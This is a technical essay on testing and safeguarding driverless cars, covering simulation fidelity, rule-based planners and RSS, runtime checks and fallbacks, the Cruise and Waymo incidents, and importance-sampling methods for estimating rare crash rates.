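The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded. In one demonstration, a simulation begins with a real event and then switches to generated data as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way.

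Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes closed-loop simulations in which, if the car brakes for a vehicle cutting across three lanes, the other vehicles react. Replayed traffic can't react to what the car does.

Mobileye's Genario produces synthetic scenes based on a failure that the company's search agent, Meteor, has found in recordings. In one example, the network seems to give too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Genario creates scenes with obstacles of different shapes, sizes and positions, then repeats them in darkness, rain, snow, glare and fog.

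Genario's method suits detection failures because the generator can record where it placed each obstacle, which is what the detector should have found. The method doesn't automatically provide the correct driving action, however. If Meteor's explanation of a failure is wrong, Genario will produce many variations of the wrong problem.

Neither company reports in its posts how closely the generated data match real sensor data. Waymo shows selected examples, including a tornado and an elephant, and Mobileye gives no failure rates before and after training with Genario.

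Generating a scene also doesn't mean the policy has learned to handle it. Waymo's February demonstrations include a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid flooded roads, according to the Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026). The column cautions against blaming such failures on the world model alone. A car may enter a closed road because it missed a sign, or because it recognised the danger but prioritised avoiding another. Training on more images of signs would help only with the first problem.

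### Checking braking and steering at the limit of grip

Small errors in a simulator matter most in the last seconds before a collision. Suppose the simulator assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², but a wet road allows only 5. At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s, the car in the example with the van then needs

$$6.9+\frac{13.9^2}{2\times5}=26.2\text{ m}$$

to stop, not the 19.0 m that the simulator predicts. Instead of stopping one metre short of the pedestrian, it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. More practice in the same simulator would only make the policy more confident that 50 km/h is a safe speed at which to pass the van. On the wet road, the car would have to pass it at no more than about 43 km/h.

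Steering and braking also share the tyres' grip. If the wet road allows 5 m/s² in total, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² has only √(5² − 4²) = 3 m/s² left for steering. If the pedestrian is 15 m ahead and the delay is 0.3 s, the car moves about 1.2 m sideways by the time it reaches the pedestrian. A simulator with separate limits for braking and steering would let the car steer at 5 m/s² and move 2.0 m, which might be enough to miss the pedestrian.

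A developer can measure these limits on a test track, on wet and dry surfaces and with new and worn tyres, and compare the real car's path with the simulated one. Combined braking and steering needs a separate test. Training can then cover the measured range of grip. The policy also needs some indication of how slippery the road is, because otherwise it has to choose the same speed for wet and dry roads.

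### Comparing sensors and re-creating real crashes

Simulated images that look convincing to a person can still make the car's detection software respond differently than it would to real ones. It is therefore more useful to compare what the software detects, and when, in real and simulated versions of the same scene. If it detects a simulated pedestrian 0.2 s earlier than a real one, a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 m more to brake in the simulator than on the road. In the example with the van, a real delay of 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s means the car collides at 19 km/h rather than stopping one metre short, even on a dry road.

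Re-creating a real crash or near-crash tests all these parts together. The developer starts the simulation a few seconds before the event, repeats the car's recorded actions, and compares the speeds, distances and outcome. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, Waymo's car would have slowed over about 3 m if it had braked at 8 m/s². If the distance in the car's log was 4 m, the real deceleration was only about 6.3 m/s², and the developer should correct the simulator before using it to judge other responses.

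A fleet's own logs are the best material for this because they include measured speeds and distances. Public crash videos are more plentiful but less precise. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs vehicles' movements from ordinary video as part of a benchmark called CrashTwin. On simulated crashes, where the true positions were known, the average error for a vehicle was 2.6 m, or 0.9 m after correcting the overall scale. That is accurate enough to show which vehicle hit which, but not whether a car could have stopped one metre short.

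Agreement with a recorded crash tests only what the driver did, so developers also need staged tests of the alternatives.

### World models that turn crashes into safe endings

A world model trained on driving recordings, like a policy trained on them, has few emergencies to learn from. It is therefore least reliable in the situations that developers most want it to generate. If the model usually gives dangerous situations a safe ending, a policy trained in it will learn that dangerous actions are safe.

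*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether models would generate crashes that had really happened. The researchers gave each model one image from each of 100 real accident videos, along with the recorded path of the car carrying the camera, and the model generated what happened next. When the generated video started half a second before the collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a crash in only 9 and 12 per cent of cases respectively.

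In many of the other cases, the generated car slowed or stopped even though its specified path led to a crash. Sometimes the gap to the vehicle ahead never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. The first error would be especially harmful in training, because the policy would get credit for braking it never did.

Realistic images don't guarantee realistic physics either. In the CrashTwin tests, Chen and colleagues compared the total momentum of two vehicles just before and after an impact:

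$$J_p=\frac{\lVert p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\sum_i m_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $p$ is the vehicles' total momentum, and $m_i$ and $v_i$ are each vehicle's mass and velocity before the impact. If a moving car hits a stationary car of the same mass, $J_p$ is 0 when both continue at half the moving car's original speed and 1 when both stop on impact. Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.77 and the larger version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.68. The reference crash videos scored 0.31, probably because of errors in reconstructing the movements.

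A video with no contact automatically scores 1, so a high average may partly reflect videos in which the crash never happened. The measure would also miss a car that passes straight through another, because the total momentum stays the same.

### Knowledge from outside driving recordings

The main reply to this circularity is that a simulator can learn from more than a fleet's own driving. Waymo makes this argument for Genie 3, whose training videos cover situations the company's fleet never encountered. The laws of physics also apply to events nobody has recorded, and engineers can stage a dangerous scene with a dummy.

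The best evidence concerns accident video. The researchers who tested Vista and GEM trained their own model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. Starting half a second before a collision, it generated the crash in 86 per cent of cases. It also generated false crashes in 8 per cent of 50 safe clips from the same video collection, and in at most 1 per cent of ordinary driving clips from another dataset.

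Even a low false crash rate matters when real crashes are rare. If one moment in 10,000 comes just before a crash, a model that wrongly predicts a crash in 1 per cent of the other moments produces about 100 false crashes for every real one. A policy trained on these predictions could become too cautious, as it could if trained against an overly aggressive attacker.

The researchers also used the models to choose between paths in 200 hard scenes where two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded. Choosing by Vista's predictions scored 0.637, choosing by their own model's predictions scored 0.783, and always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

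They then staged six crossings in front of a real van driven slowly by a person, using a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart that in some trials came out from behind a parked car. At ten moments in each trial, they used each model's predictions to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, the choice was to brake at all 30 moments with the new model and at only 9 with Vista. Before the crossing, when braking was unnecessary, the choice was to brake at 3 of 30 moments with the new model and at none with Vista. This is encouraging evidence of transfer because the new model had not trained on any data from the van, but the speeds were low and the model never controlled the van.

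Training a video model to follow physical laws also reduces its errors, though they remain larger than those in the reference videos. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller version of Cosmos-Predict2 on simulated and real crashes and penalised violations of physical laws. Its momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65, about 40 per cent of the way to the score for the reference videos. Physics-based synthetic images can also improve perception. NVIDIA's *Bringing Far-Field Objects into Focus with Synthetic Data for Camera-Based AV Perception* describes adding nearly 100,000 of them to the training data for a detection network. This improved the network's score for cars 190 to 200 m away, which accounts for both missed cars and false detections, by up to 33 per cent.

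Accident videos still show only what one driver did. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous actions from a conventional driving simulator to recordings of human driving, so that a world model can learn what follows from a swerve that no recorded driver attempted. However, the model also learns any mistakes in the simulator's physics and traffic.

Staged tests can help correct the simulated physics, since a real car can swerve around a dummy on a wet track. But they don't show how a pedestrian would react, because a dummy on a cart doesn't freeze, jump back or run into the path of the swerving car.

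## Adding hand-written rules, runtime checks and a fallback

A policy will meet emergencies on the road that its simulator left out or got wrong, no matter how many simulated ones it was trained on. Developers therefore add parts that don't rely on the policy having learned the right action. These include hand-written driving rules, checks on the policy's planned paths, and a *fallback*, which is what the car does when its normal driving system can't continue safely.

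### How hand-written rules beat learned planners in 2023

A rule-based planner calculates the car's path with formulas that people wrote and can read. A well-known example is the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that also controls nuPlan's reactive traffic. The car follows the centre of its lane, and the formula sets its acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_{\text{target}})^{\delta}-a\,(m/g)^2$$

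Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{target}}$ its target speed, $g$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $m$ the safety margin. The designer also chooses the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. With $a$ = 1 m/s² and $m$ = 10 m, a car at its target speed brakes at 0.25 m/s² when the gap is 20 m and at 4 m/s² when it is 5 m.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) builds a planner called PDM-Closed on this formula. The planner forecasts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane (the centre and one metre to either side). It simulates each path for four seconds, scores it for obeying traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best path leads to a collision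 within two seconds, the car brakes as hard as it can.

PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic on val14, the set of common nuPlan scenes. The car-following formula alone scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72. A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned part changed only the path more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller doesn't use that part of the path, so the changes improved the open-loop score without affecting how the car drove.

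PDM-Closed did better partly because it tested its options before choosing, whereas the learned planners copied drivers and then drifted in closed loop. When Dauner and colleagues removed its forecasts of other road users, its score fell to 86. The benchmark also suited PDM-Closed, which used a scoring formula very similar to nuPlan's own and received a detailed map and everyone's exact position. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that planners based on the car-following formula may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding traffic uses the same formula. That can't account for much of the lead, because PDM-Closed still scored 93 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

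PDM-Closed handles one version of the van emergency well. When the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car is 1.4 seconds away, so the two-second rule makes it brake at once. But if the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car has to move about 2 m sideways, and the planner never changes lanes or considers a path more than a metre from the lane centre. It also doesn't slow down for the van beforehand, because its forecasts include only people it has already detected.

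Engineers can fix each of these gaps with another rule or more candidate paths, but they have to think of the gap first. Planners trained by self-play now score higher than PDM-Closed on both common and unusual scenes. The 2023 result is therefore better evidence that imitation is weak than that rules are strong. People can still sometimes prove what a rule will do, an advantage that no benchmark score measures.

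### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule at Mobileye and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

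or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$ while the rear car is still accelerating at $a_{\text{acc}}$. After the response time, the rear car brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² and can then count on braking at 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². Then

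$$d_{\min}=15+0.25+\frac{31^2}{8}-\frac{30^2}{16}=79.1\text{ m}$$

The proof only has to check the gap at the start and at the end, because once the front car is slower, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to brake within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat the argument for each such episode to show that the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a check of this result with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The check covers movement along the lane but not sideways, and its guarantee carries over to code generated from the proven model.

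The guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, and the required gap depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Safe gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 79 m |
| The rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The front car might stop instantly, for example by hitting a wall | 135 m |

Planning for the last case everywhere would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide which behaviour a car may reasonably expect from others. They also note that no rule can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

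RSS also includes a rule about taking care where visibility is limited, which applies to the parked van. Suppose the car responds in 0.5 s without accelerating and then brakes at 4 m/s². To stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, it has to approach at no more than 39 km/h. For one who steps out 5 m ahead, the limit is 17 km/h. The formula gives a speed for either distance, but people have to decide which distance is reasonable to assume on a given street.

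### Why perception errors pass through a rule

A proof about driving rules assumes the car's measurements are correct. In the example at 30 m/s, suppose the front car is travelling at 28 m/s but the sensors measure 30 m/s. The rear car then keeps a gap of 79 m when it needs 86 m. If the sensors miss the front car, the rule sets no limit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately and propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect every object. Suppose each system makes a dangerous error in one of every 30,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, which is close to the paper's target of one fatal accident per billion hours. Developers can measure each system's error rate with about 100,000 hours of recordings.

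The calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If some condition, such as low sun on a wet road, makes both systems fail in one hour out of ten million, they fail together about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. Shared errors are especially likely in emergencies, because a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van is hard for any sensor to detect.

### Checking each path before the car follows it

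Waymo's August 2026 post on lessons from driverless operation describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the main system proposes. The layer compares the path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo says the layer also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it doesn't rely only on fixed rules.

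Waymo's description doesn't include how often the layer misses a dangerous path or rejects a safe one. The layer's value also depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the main system. Suppose the main system proposes a dangerous path in 5 per cent of emergencies, and the layer misses a tenth of those paths. If the errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of emergencies still go wrong. But if half of the dangerous paths occur because neither system detected a pedestrian, the layer misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, so 2.75 per cent of emergencies go wrong.

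After rejecting a path, the car needs another one. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from the driverless-car company Nuro. The policy gives each candidate path a probability, and a network estimates the path's risks. The method discards the risky paths and chooses among the rest. For example, the policy might give keeping speed a probability of 60 per cent, braking gently 30 per cent and braking hard 10 per cent. If the method discards the first two as too risky, the car brakes hard. If it discards all three, a separate recovery policy takes over.

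Learned risk estimates can fail in the same way as value estimates. If the training data contain no swerves into oncoming traffic, the estimated risk of one is a guess, and if it is too low, the swerve is allowed. A fixed rule against entering an occupied lane doesn't have this problem, provided the car has detected the oncoming vehicle.

Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye divides driving between a fast layer and a slower one. The fast layer handles steering, braking and immediate safety dozens of times a second. The slower layer interprets the scene, such as a police officer blocking a lane, and changes the car's priorities without steering it. For example, it might make the car more cautious or tell it not to overtake. Near a school, such a layer could slow the car before any child is visible. In the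 emergency with the van, that matters more than anything a slow layer could do once a child is visible.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A car could also drive more cautiously whenever a situation differs from its training data. The system can detect this by comparing the scene's embedding with those of the training scenes, or by measuring how much the outputs of several networks differ. Both methods produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm.

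Suppose the detector's scores average 0 for familiar scenes and 3 for new kinds of emergency, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The detector scores each minute of driving once, and a million miles at 25 mph take 2.4 million minutes. In the earlier example, a fleet met about 12 emergencies of a new kind over that distance.

| Score that raises an alarm | New kinds missed | New kinds caught per million miles | False alarms per million miles |
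|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 10 | 55,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 84% | 2 | 76 |

These rates are invented, but any detector has the same trade-off, which is severe because real emergencies are rare. At the lowest threshold, the car has a false alarm every 18 miles. That may be acceptable if the car only slows down a little each time, but not if it stops in its lane or requests human help.

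To measure the detector's real rates of misses and false alarms, a developer can leave whole kinds of emergency out of its training, count how many of those emergencies it misses, and then count its false alarms in ordinary driving. The developer also needs to record when each alarm came. In the emergency with the van, the car has only 0.57 seconds between the pedestrian's appearance and the last moment to start braking, so an alarm after one second counts as a miss.

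### Cruise's car pulls over with a pedestrian underneath

An alarm or a rejected path is useful only if the car then does something safer. Many driverless cars respond by stopping or pulling over, but after a crash that can be the wrong decision.

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors. After its car injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, Cruise (2024) filed the findings of a law firm and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, with a California regulator. A human-driven Nissan had hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, when it was 6.6 m from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that the car would just have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It started braking half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph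 (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent traced this to the software, which had an inaccurate position for the woman and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Its fallback for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and kept driving. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because the software had detected that someone was trapped.

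Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry calls a stopped position at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but the definition doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that public criticism of driverless cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly.

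Suppose pulling over after a crash earns 1 point because it clears the lane, but loses 100 points if someone is under the car. Staying still is then better if the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 per cent. The chance is much higher than that after hitting a person, and probably lower after a scrape with another car. The right fallback therefore depends on what the car has just hit, which this car got wrong.

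Cruise also had almost no experience of such crashes to learn from. The law firm's report describes this one as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 because the software could make them pull over after a collision when they should stay still.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

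Two years later, many Waymo cars in San Francisco had the opposite problem and stayed still when they needed to move. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

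In a later filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself.

The remaining stops mattered, by the city's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the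 power cut. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand.

Even a small excess of requests over what staff can answer can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help waits 7.5 minutes. Staffing for the average day isn't enough, because a power cut makes many cars need help at the same time. The cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as independent.

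Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. These changes address this kind of event, but other events can also strand many cars. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes another suspension in November, when cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm.

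A developer should therefore test the fallback as thoroughly as normal driving. Tests of a single car should simulate the seconds after a collision, with people in places the sensors can't cover. Tests of a fleet should simulate hundreds of requests at once, measure how long the last car waits, and check whether it is blocking a fire engine.

### Structured systems and end-to-end learning

Companies disagree about how much of the system should be built from separate parts that people can inspect. Waymo argues that people can't easily understand the decisions of a purely end-to-end network, which turns images directly into steering commands. It regards its separate checking layer as essential for driverless cars. Mobileye makes a similar argument for RSS, that engineers can test whether a car kept a defined distance but can't read the reason for a decision from a network's weights.

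Tesla and Wayve have built their systems around end-to-end learning. The main argument for this design is that when engineers split driving into separate programs, they decide in advance what information passes between them, and the rest is lost. In the Cruise crash, for example, one of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither identified nor tracked them after the impact. A single network could have used the image directly to decide whether to move. But it would still have needed to learn what the image meant, and in five million miles Cruise had no earlier pedestrian injury to train it on.

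The two sides are closer than the debate suggests. Waymo now favours fewer, larger networks over many specialised ones, because it found the older design impossible to maintain and wants its networks to learn from data what is relevant. RSS doesn't depend on how a car produces its path, so an end-to-end system could use it too. The system would then need a separate way to measure the positions and speeds of other road users, which would restore some of the structure that end-to-end learning removes. All four companies have a commercial interest in the design they chose.

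Independent critics raise problems that neither design solves. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the power cut exposed an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for regulation of how companies use remote help. Koopman also objects to developers dismissing a scenario because it seems far-fetched. Just after the October 2023 crash, some Cruise staff described being able to track a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic".

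## Testing for rare failures before release

Before a company removes the human driver, it has to estimate how often the whole system will crash, including its checks and fallback. Test driving alone is too slow. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the human crash rate in Michigan at three per million miles. A car with the same rate would have to drive about 33 million miles to have 100 crashes, enough to estimate its crash rate with an error of about 10 per cent. After a major software change, much of that driving would no longer count towards the estimate.

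### Making dangerous cases more common in tests

Suppose one cut-in in a million ends in a crash. A developer who simulates 100,000 ordinary cut-ins should expect 0.1 crashes, and there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous cases more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for crashes is

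$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{test }i\text{ ends in a crash}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests and $x_i$ is what the other road users do in test $i$. $p(x_i)$ is how likely that behavior is in normal traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is how likely it is in the tests. The ratio $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$ is the test's *weight*.

Suppose the crashes all come from very close, fast cut-ins, which make up one cut-in in 10,000 and end in a crash 1 per cent of the time. If the developer samples them 1,000 times as often, they make up 10,000 of the 100,000 tests. About 100 of them end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 1/1,000:

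$$\hat p=\frac{100\times 0.001}{100{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

A count of 100 typically varies by about $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the error is about 10 per cent. Ordinary tests would need 100 million cut-ins to be as precise.

The method works badly if the developer is wrong about which cases are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected bug means that gentle cut-ins also end in a crash one time in a million, so the true rate is two in a million. There is a 91 per cent chance that none of the 90,000 gentle cut-ins in the tests ends in a crash, which leaves the estimate at about one in a million. If one does end in a crash, that crash has a weight of about 1.1, as much as 1,100 of the other crashes, and the estimate jumps to 12 in a million. The estimate is right on average, but any single set of tests is likely to be well off.

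In a longer drive, the weight is the product of the ratios for everything the other road users do. Suppose a car cuts in with a probability of 0.001 in normal traffic and 0.1 in the test, a ratio of 0.01. If it then brakes hard with a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.5 in the test, a ratio of 0.02, the weight is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Changing many decisions would make the weights so uneven that a few tests would dominate the result. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore changes one car's behaviour at a time, and only when a crash is possible. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make a manoeuvre by the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, and favours the manoeuvres with the highest product.

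### Dense reinforcement learning for testing

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose the dangerous manoeuvres of simulated traffic around the car under test. The network learns when a nearby car should cut in or brake, and with what probability. Crashes with large weights lower its reward because they make the estimated crash rate erratic.

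Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because crashes are so rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no crash could happen within about a second, then joins the remaining moments together and trains only on them. In one example, a car cuts in and makes the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changes lanes and causes a crash. Training skips the 28 uneventful steps in between and links the crash directly to the cut-in.

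To check that this helps, Feng and colleagues trained two networks to cause as many crashes as possible. The network trained on every step never improved, while the one trained on only the critical steps, 0.7 per cent of the total, learned to raise the crash rate.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested policy crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 m in normal traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the trained traffic agreed with the rate in normal traffic. Reaching a margin of error of 30 per cent took 91,000 drives in the trained traffic and 190 million in normal traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The reduction in drives was smaller than the increase in crashes, which were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic. This is because the crashes had uneven weights, so the estimate required about 290 of them instead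 of 30.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on a motorway track and an urban track. Reaching the same margin of error took 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban track, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million in normal traffic. The often-quoted speed-up of 100,000 times comes from these track tests. The researchers had checked their simulation result against tests in normal traffic, but they couldn't run the millions of track tests needed to do the same here. With so few tests, they could easily have missed a rare crash with a large weight, and the margin of error wouldn't reflect it.

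### Crash rates and separate skills

Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic to the particular car being tested. The two papers by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, combine a crash-rate estimate with separate tests of 14 driving skills.

Their simulated drivers make human errors. Each has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and the researchers adjusted the error rates until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. This close match is less impressive because the researchers had tuned the model to match crash data.

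In this traffic, a recent version of Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate comes from about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban route. The laps also exposed unexpected problems. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a path around a car that had edged into its way. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

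Autoware passed only six of the 14 skill tests. A single collision was enough to fail a test. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Cases ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 79% |
| Car cutting in | 0% |
| Oncoming car entering the lane | 71% |
| Oncoming car turning left across the path | 56% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

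These tests left out cases that were too hard for any driver in the human data. Autoware also received everyone's exact position, so errors in detecting pedestrians or cars would add to these failures. A developer who knew only the overall crash rate would not know that Autoware stops for pedestrians on crossings but hits most of those who cross elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla in ten cases, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a child dummy crossing the road. It passed all ten at about 20 mph (32 km/h). Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

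Autoware is far less reliable than a commercial system, so its failures are easy to find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, the planner of a driverless truck, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a vehicle cutting in front of the truck on a motorway and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck did not crash in 2,000 ordinary simulations. After 1,000 training runs, a reinforcement learning method that searches for harmful errors caused a crash in 95 per cent of 300 runs. A method based on a diffusion model caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but with much more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

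This is good evidence that targeted search finds failures that ordinary simulation misses. It doesn't give a crash rate for the road, because Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit for the sensor errors instead of measuring them.

### A missing kind of event adds nothing to the estimate

Importance sampling can make an estimate of the crash rate precise, but only for the traffic in the model, and running more tests doesn't correct errors in that model. If the model contains no pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, then $p(x)$ is zero for every such event, the tests never include one, and the estimated crash rate is the same however the policy responds to them. If the model includes them but makes them ten times too rare, their contribution to the estimated crash rate is ten times too small.

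Tests can greatly underestimate the crash rate when the model leaves out some kinds of emergency. Suppose a fleet meets 100 emergencies per million miles, and 12 of them are of kinds missing from the model, as in the earlier Good-Turing example. If the policy crashes in 1 per cent of the 88 modelled emergencies and half of the other 12, it crashes 6.88 times per million miles. The tests would give an estimate of 0.88, with a narrow margin of error.

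Feng and colleagues modelled mainly moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and they say that modelling weather and other conditions would need more data. All the crashes illustrated in the 2026 study are between vehicles. If the study's traffic model has no pedestrians, the figure of one crash per 330 miles does not include Autoware's failures with people crossing the road.

Researchers have tried to depend less on the traffic model. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated road users. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of a range of possible situations is dangerous, regardless of how likely each one is. This avoids errors from wrong probabilities, but it counts bizarre situations as much as common ones and still leaves out anything outside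 that range.

### Comparing the car with an attentive human

Another kind of test compares the car with a model of a good human driver in the same emergency. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it.

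NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

$$t_{\text{response}}=a+b\,t_{\text{unfold}}$$

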